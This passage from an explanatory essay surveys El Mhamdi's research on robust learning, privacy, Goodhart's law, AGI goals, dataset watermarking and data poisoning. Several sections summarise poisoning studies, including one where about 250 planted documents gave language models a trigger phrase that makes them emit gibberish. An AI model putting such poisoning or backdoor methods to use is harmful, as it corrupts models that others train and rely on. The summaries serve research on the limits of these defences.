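Both theorems apply to every method, but only for the worst possible data. In the poisoning proof, the honest users in the second scenario all agree except for one, who holds the most extreme opposite value possible. Real gradients are unlikely to look like that. If honest gradients follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, there are known statistical methods whose error barely depends on the number of parameters. However, those methods need more users than parameters, so they are little help with a trillion-parameter model. The paper's concern therefore still stands, though its exact figures may not apply to real gradients.

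A more basic difficulty is that the theorems measure distances between lists of numbers, while people care about what a model does. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the model's answers. A squared error of a million could in principle be harmless, while a much smaller one could be disastrous.

The paper argues that testing a model's behaviour instead of examining its parameters is unreliable, because there are far too many possible prompts. It cites a study of YouTube in which searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only the first phrase would have missed the unscientific videos. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't show that a distance between parameters measures harm.

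The figure of a million also depends on the assumption that Δ grows like √d, which is right if gradients vary by the same amount in each parameter regardless of model size. If the total length of a gradient stays at 1 as models grow, the same bound gives a squared error of about a millionth. In both cases the error is a thousandth of Δ, and its importance depends on the length of the honest average. The error hardly matters when honest gradients mostly agree, because their average is nearly as long as each of them, but it may be larger than the average when they mostly cancel out. According to the paper, this happens near the end of training, when the average is small but individual gradients may still be long. The extent to which it happens in a real language model has to be measured.

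In 2022, Xuechen Li and colleagues measured gradients during the fine-tuning of language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They found that most of the gradient lies in a few directions, so keeping the fine-tuning data private reduces accuracy much less than the number of parameters suggests. El Mhamdi and his co-authors had responded to earlier results of this kind by pointing out that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger dataset used before it.

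That answer doesn't apply to VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of 2. When Google's researchers gave the model the openings of passages from its training data, they detected no memorised continuations. But Google said the model was about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is the kind of loss of quality the paper predicts.

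VaultGemma's size is also consistent with the paper. Its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, and its training data contained about 13 billion such sequences, so there were more than ten protected sequences for every parameter. The guarantee doesn't cover all of a person's data. El Mhamdi and his co-authors had criticised this weaker kind of privacy in 2022, because a secret that someone repeats loses its protection. By their simple calculation, a fact that appears in five sequences has an effective ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. VaultGemma therefore shows that a useful private model is possible at a modest size, but not whether anyone can build one that competes with the best models and protects people's complete data.

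The most relevant evidence on poisoning came in October 2025 from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

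This is far below one in a thousand, which supports the paper's claim that a tiny share of bad data can corrupt a model. But the result doesn't match what the paper's formula suggests. The largest model had about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its training data was larger by a similar factor. If each document counts as a user, the minimum error for a fixed number of poisoned documents falls to about a fifth, yet the attack worked just as well. This is likely because the honest documents never contained the trigger phrase, so nothing in them pushed the model the other way. The averaging bound describes hostile and honest users pushing the same parameters in different directions, which largely didn't happen in this attack.

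Gibberish is a mild form of harm, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more dangerous behaviour, such as ignoring safety rules.

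## What are his views on the aims of AI, and what has he studied since leaving Google?

El Mhamdi set out his views on what AI should be for well before he left Google. According to *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), he and Lê-Nguyên Hoang argued in *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019) that the algorithms that choose what people read and watch will inevitably do harm on a large scale unless society invests heavily, in money and thought, in making them "robustly beneficial". The book isn't hostile to algorithms. El Mhamdi and Hoang note that the word comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, whom they describe as a lawyer who wanted court decisions, on inheritance for example, to be transparent, repeatable and open to correction.

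### Tournesol

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a website that collects people's judgments about which videos deserve a wide audience. El Mhamdi, Hoang and their colleagues started from the premise that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data. Recommendation algorithms learn mostly from what users click, watch and post, so the team wanted to give them better data. In 2019, these algorithms accounted for 70% of the billion hours that people spent on YouTube each day.

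A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider between them, from 0 if the left one is far better to 100 if the right one is. By default, the only criterion is whether a video should be widely recommended, but contributors can add nine others, such as reliability and clarity. They can also indicate how confident they are. The team preferred comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently. For example, if only very rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video, it may get a lower reliability score than a worse video rated by more lenient viewers.

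An algorithm then calculates a score for each video, and it must limit the effect of people who exaggerate. If five contributors think a video deserves 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70, the average is 54, but the last contributor can raise it to 60 by claiming to think 100. The median, or middle value, stays at 50. Tournesol uses a similar principle, "one contributor, one unit force", which limits how strongly each person can pull a score, however extreme their opinion. Contributors then have little to gain by misreporting their views, though the guarantee is only approximate.

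This doesn't help if one person controls a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore trusts accounts with email addresses from institutions unlikely to issue fake ones, such as EPFL or the World Health Organization. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most potential contributors, and it presumably tilts the results towards the opinions of academics and professionals. To remedy this, they planned to let verified members vouch for others. They add that no algorithm can protect the scores if most contributors are malicious.

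### When a measure becomes a target

Platforms use clicks and watch time because they can't directly measure how much good a recommendation does. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out mathematically when this happens. Their model is

measure = goal + gap

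The goal is what we really want, and the gap is everything else that affects the measure. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest measure. Most of the paper assumes that the gap is independent of the goal.

The outcome depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true worth, or how often that gap is extreme. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos, half worth 10 and half worth nothing. For 990 of them, the measure equals the true worth. The other ten, five good and five worthless, went viral by accident, which added between 100 and 1,000 to their measure. If the platform promotes the top 100, it gets the ten viral videos and 90 good ones, worth 9.5 on average. If it promotes only the top ten, it gets only the viral videos, and the average drops to 5, the same as choosing at random.

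El Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gap between goal and measure follows an exponential distribution, the weak law holds, and the goal improves at first and then levels off. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected options falls to zero, but so slowly that it hardly matters. The strong law appears when the gap follows a power law, in which very large values are much more common, and has a heavier tail than the goal.

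This happens because a good option needs less luck to be selected. Suppose an option is selected if its measure is at least 10, and the probability density of the gap between measure and goal falls with the fourth power of the gap's size. An option with a goal of 0 needs a gap of at least 10, and gaps above 10 average 15. An option with a goal of 1 needs a gap of only 9, and gaps above 9 average 13.5, which makes its average measure 14.5. So among selected options, the worse one has the higher measure on average.

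Even then, the harm is limited if the goal and the gap are independent. When the goal is evenly spread, extreme optimisation erases all earlier gains but does no worse than chance. The result can be worse than chance only if the gap depends on the goal. El Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which the worst options have the heaviest tails and the goal falls without limit.

They also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed gaps. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, it is risky to be more selective than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to every heavy tail. In one example where the goal is also heavy-tailed, selection should become risky at about one option in 256 under the rule, but harm began only at about one in four million.

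Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm is closer to the problem that motivated the paper. A user's tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown them, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The simulation shows that choosing by a measure can give a very poor result even when the measure correlates well with the goal, though El Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real platforms.

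According to a footnote in the paper, some of Google's main reviewers for "sensitive topics" accepted a paragraph about the harms of recommendation algorithms as long as it named other platforms and not YouTube, and this delayed publication. El Mhamdi made a similar but less specific complaint about his paper on large AI models. In both cases, only his side is public.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. For bell curves, they found that the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure disappears, if the goal varies more than the gap. They call this the benign law. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the gap a variance of 1, about 80% of a very high measure reflects the goal when the two are independent, and about 71% when their covariance is 1.

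They also changed the definitions. The strong law now requires the goal to fall to its lowest possible value, so a return to the average, as in the example of the viral videos, counts only as weak. They construct a single example of the new strong law, in which large gaps tend to accompany low values of the goal. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, so a designer can't judge how dangerous a measure is from the weight of the tail alone. They suggest combining several measures of the same goal, which might make the result harder to distort.

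### The case against aiming for AGI

Several leading AI companies have declared artificial general intelligence (AGI) their aim. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), El Mhamdi and fifteen co-authors argue that researchers should not adopt it as theirs. The co-authors include Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethical AI team.

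Their main complaint is that people who use the term "AGI" seem to agree on a goal when they don't. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports, AGI is achieved only once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one definition but not the other.

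Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that this vagueness damages research. If nobody has specified what would count as failure, almost any result can pass for progress. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a value judgment, but researchers often present it as a technical matter. High benchmark scores help researchers win funding and advance their careers, even when the benchmarks predict little about real use. Developers can also cite a system's generality as a reason to put off deciding what it is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt". Because work on AGI takes enormous computing power, a few companies end up choosing goals that affect everyone.

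They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them in parallel, divide computing power more evenly among them, and involve other disciplines and the people affected. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is hardly more precise than AGI, but it draws attention to whether a technology helps anyone.

Supporters of AGI can reply that a poorly defined goal needs a better definition, and that a shared ambition can unite a large field. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition in 2023, with levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions may avoid some of the problems, and that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids them all. But they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts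 with having many specific ones, and that the term "AGI" is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix. Their case is weakest on cause and effect, because benchmark chasing and poor experimental design are also common in research unrelated to AGI, and they argue mostly by example that AGI makes these problems worse.

In a separate paper, *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) address the most practical argument for general systems, which is that they work well. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, so a model with trillions of parameters that only recommends videos is specialised. They concede that ever larger models trained on ever more varied data have performed spectacularly, and they cite a statistical reason. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce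 the total expected error by combining the data, even if the quantities are unrelated.

They reply that this ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data is safe. Once the data is combined, poison in one part can affect everything the model does. A component with a single function is also easier to test and restrict. SHA-256, a function that security software uses to fingerprint data, has withstood years of scrutiny partly because it does only one thing. If a specialised component fails, it can damage only what it had permission to access. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised systems more heavily than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

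These are good reasons to build software from limited parts, but they are less persuasive for tasks that nobody can specify precisely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that such tasks include translation, drafting emails and recommending content. People turn to general models for these tasks.

### Research at École Polytechnique

El Mhamdi is a professor at École Polytechnique, where he works in CMAP, the school's centre for applied mathematics. His 2024 paper with Hoang and the 2025 paper on specialisation also list both of them as affiliated with Calicarpa, in Switzerland.

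Much of his recent work is with two groups. He studies data poisoning with Wassim Bouaziz and Nicolas Usunier, who both worked at Meta. With co-authors including Alain Durmus, Éric Moulines and Michael Jordan, he studies the incentives of people who train a model together. IP Paris also lists two chapters dated January 2026 with other co-authors. One is about combining several models in federated learning. The other is about the robustness of neuromorphic networks, which imitate the brain more closely than standard neural networks do, and is close to his thesis work on failing neurons.

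### Proving that a model used a dataset

Data poisoning can also serve the owner of the data. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, developed a way to show that someone has trained an image classifier on a published dataset, without seeing the inside of the model. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its method has three steps:

1. The owner creates secret keys. Each key is an image of random noise paired with a label drawn at random from the dataset's classes.
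2. The owner slightly alters a small share of the real images and leaves their labels unchanged. An algorithm chooses the alterations so that training on these images pushes a model in nearly the same direction as training on the keys would.
3. The owner shows the keys to a suspect model and counts how often the secret label is among its top ten guesses.

Because the labels are random, a model that never saw the altered data can only match them by luck. In the experiments, which used the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, the chance of a match is 1% per key, and the chance of matching at least nine keys out of ten is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Earlier methods that planted a hidden trigger in the data did not offer this guarantee against false accusations.

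Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of the images and trained four models on the result. On average the models matched 87.5% of the keys, and the combined probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 64.2%, the same as without the alterations. The published probabilities are slightly too small because the team created twenty keys and kept the ten that worked best in its own optimisation, so the remaining labels were no longer perfectly random. But even nine matches among all twenty keys would have a probability of less than one in a trillion by chance.

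The test is much weaker when the owner guesses wrongly how the other party will train its model. If the two varied the training images in different ways, the share of matched keys fell to between 15% and 32.5%. If they also used different families of neural network, usually about one key in ten matched, and an innocent model has almost a 10% chance of achieving that. With only 0.01% of the images altered, the method failed even under ideal conditions. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tested mixing the marked dataset with others, a serious gap because developers often combine datasets. A 2025 paper by the same three researchers extends the approach to audio.

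### Poisoning that ruins a model

The same team also studied whether bad data can do as much damage as false gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang and Villemaud had shown an equivalence between the two only for simple models. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) started from a harmful gradient and searched for images that would produce a similar one. In the worst case, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a neural network to random guessing. They describe their method as the first poisoning attack to make a neural network completely useless.

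Poisoning was still less effective than false gradients overall, because there may be no real image that produces exactly the gradient an attacker wants. The attacker also had the unusual ability to see the model's parameters and choose new poison at every step. The result therefore shows how harmful data can be in principle, but not that someone could do the same by planting a fixed set of documents or pictures on the internet.

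### Why contributors with good data may leave

Honest people can also ruin a joint project by leaving it. In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw. The average quality then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

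Suppose three hospitals could each train a model on their own data, with errors of 1%, 2% and 3%. If they pool their data, the shared model's error is the average of the members' errors, minus 0.4 points because there is more data. Together they get 1.6%, so the first hospital is better off alone. The other two would then get 2.1%, so the second leaves as well, and only the hospital with the worst data remains.

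A coordinator who knew the quality of everyone's data could prevent this. In the paper's model, participants want an accurate result but find collecting data a burden. The best plan is to admit everyone, collect data only from those with the best data, and never require so much that they would rather work alone. The plan fails if the coordinator has to rely on participants' own reports of their data quality, because contributors with better data have to collect less, which gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Capitaine and colleagues proved that in every Nash equilibrium of this arrangement, where no participant can gain by changing only their own choice, either nobody joins or only the participant with the worst data does.

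Payments could solve the problem, but a joint project may not have the money to pay the participants who would need to receive it. The proposed alternative is for the coordinator to compare a small sample of each participant's data with a trusted sample. The coordinator then sets contributions according to the estimated quality, allowing for error to avoid asking for too much.

To compare the two samples for a classifier with two possible answers, the coordinator reverses all the labels in the participant's sample, adds the trusted sample and trains a model on both. If the two samples follow the same pattern, no model can fit both the original and the reversed labels, so the error stays high. A low error means the participant's data differs from the trusted data.

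With this check, everyone joining becomes a stable outcome with high probability. There may be other stable outcomes, so the participants could still settle on a worse one. The guarantee covers a single participant leaving, but not a group leaving to start its own project. It also assumes that everyone makes the same trade-off between accuracy and the cost of data, which is unlikely if a large hospital and a small clinic train a model together.
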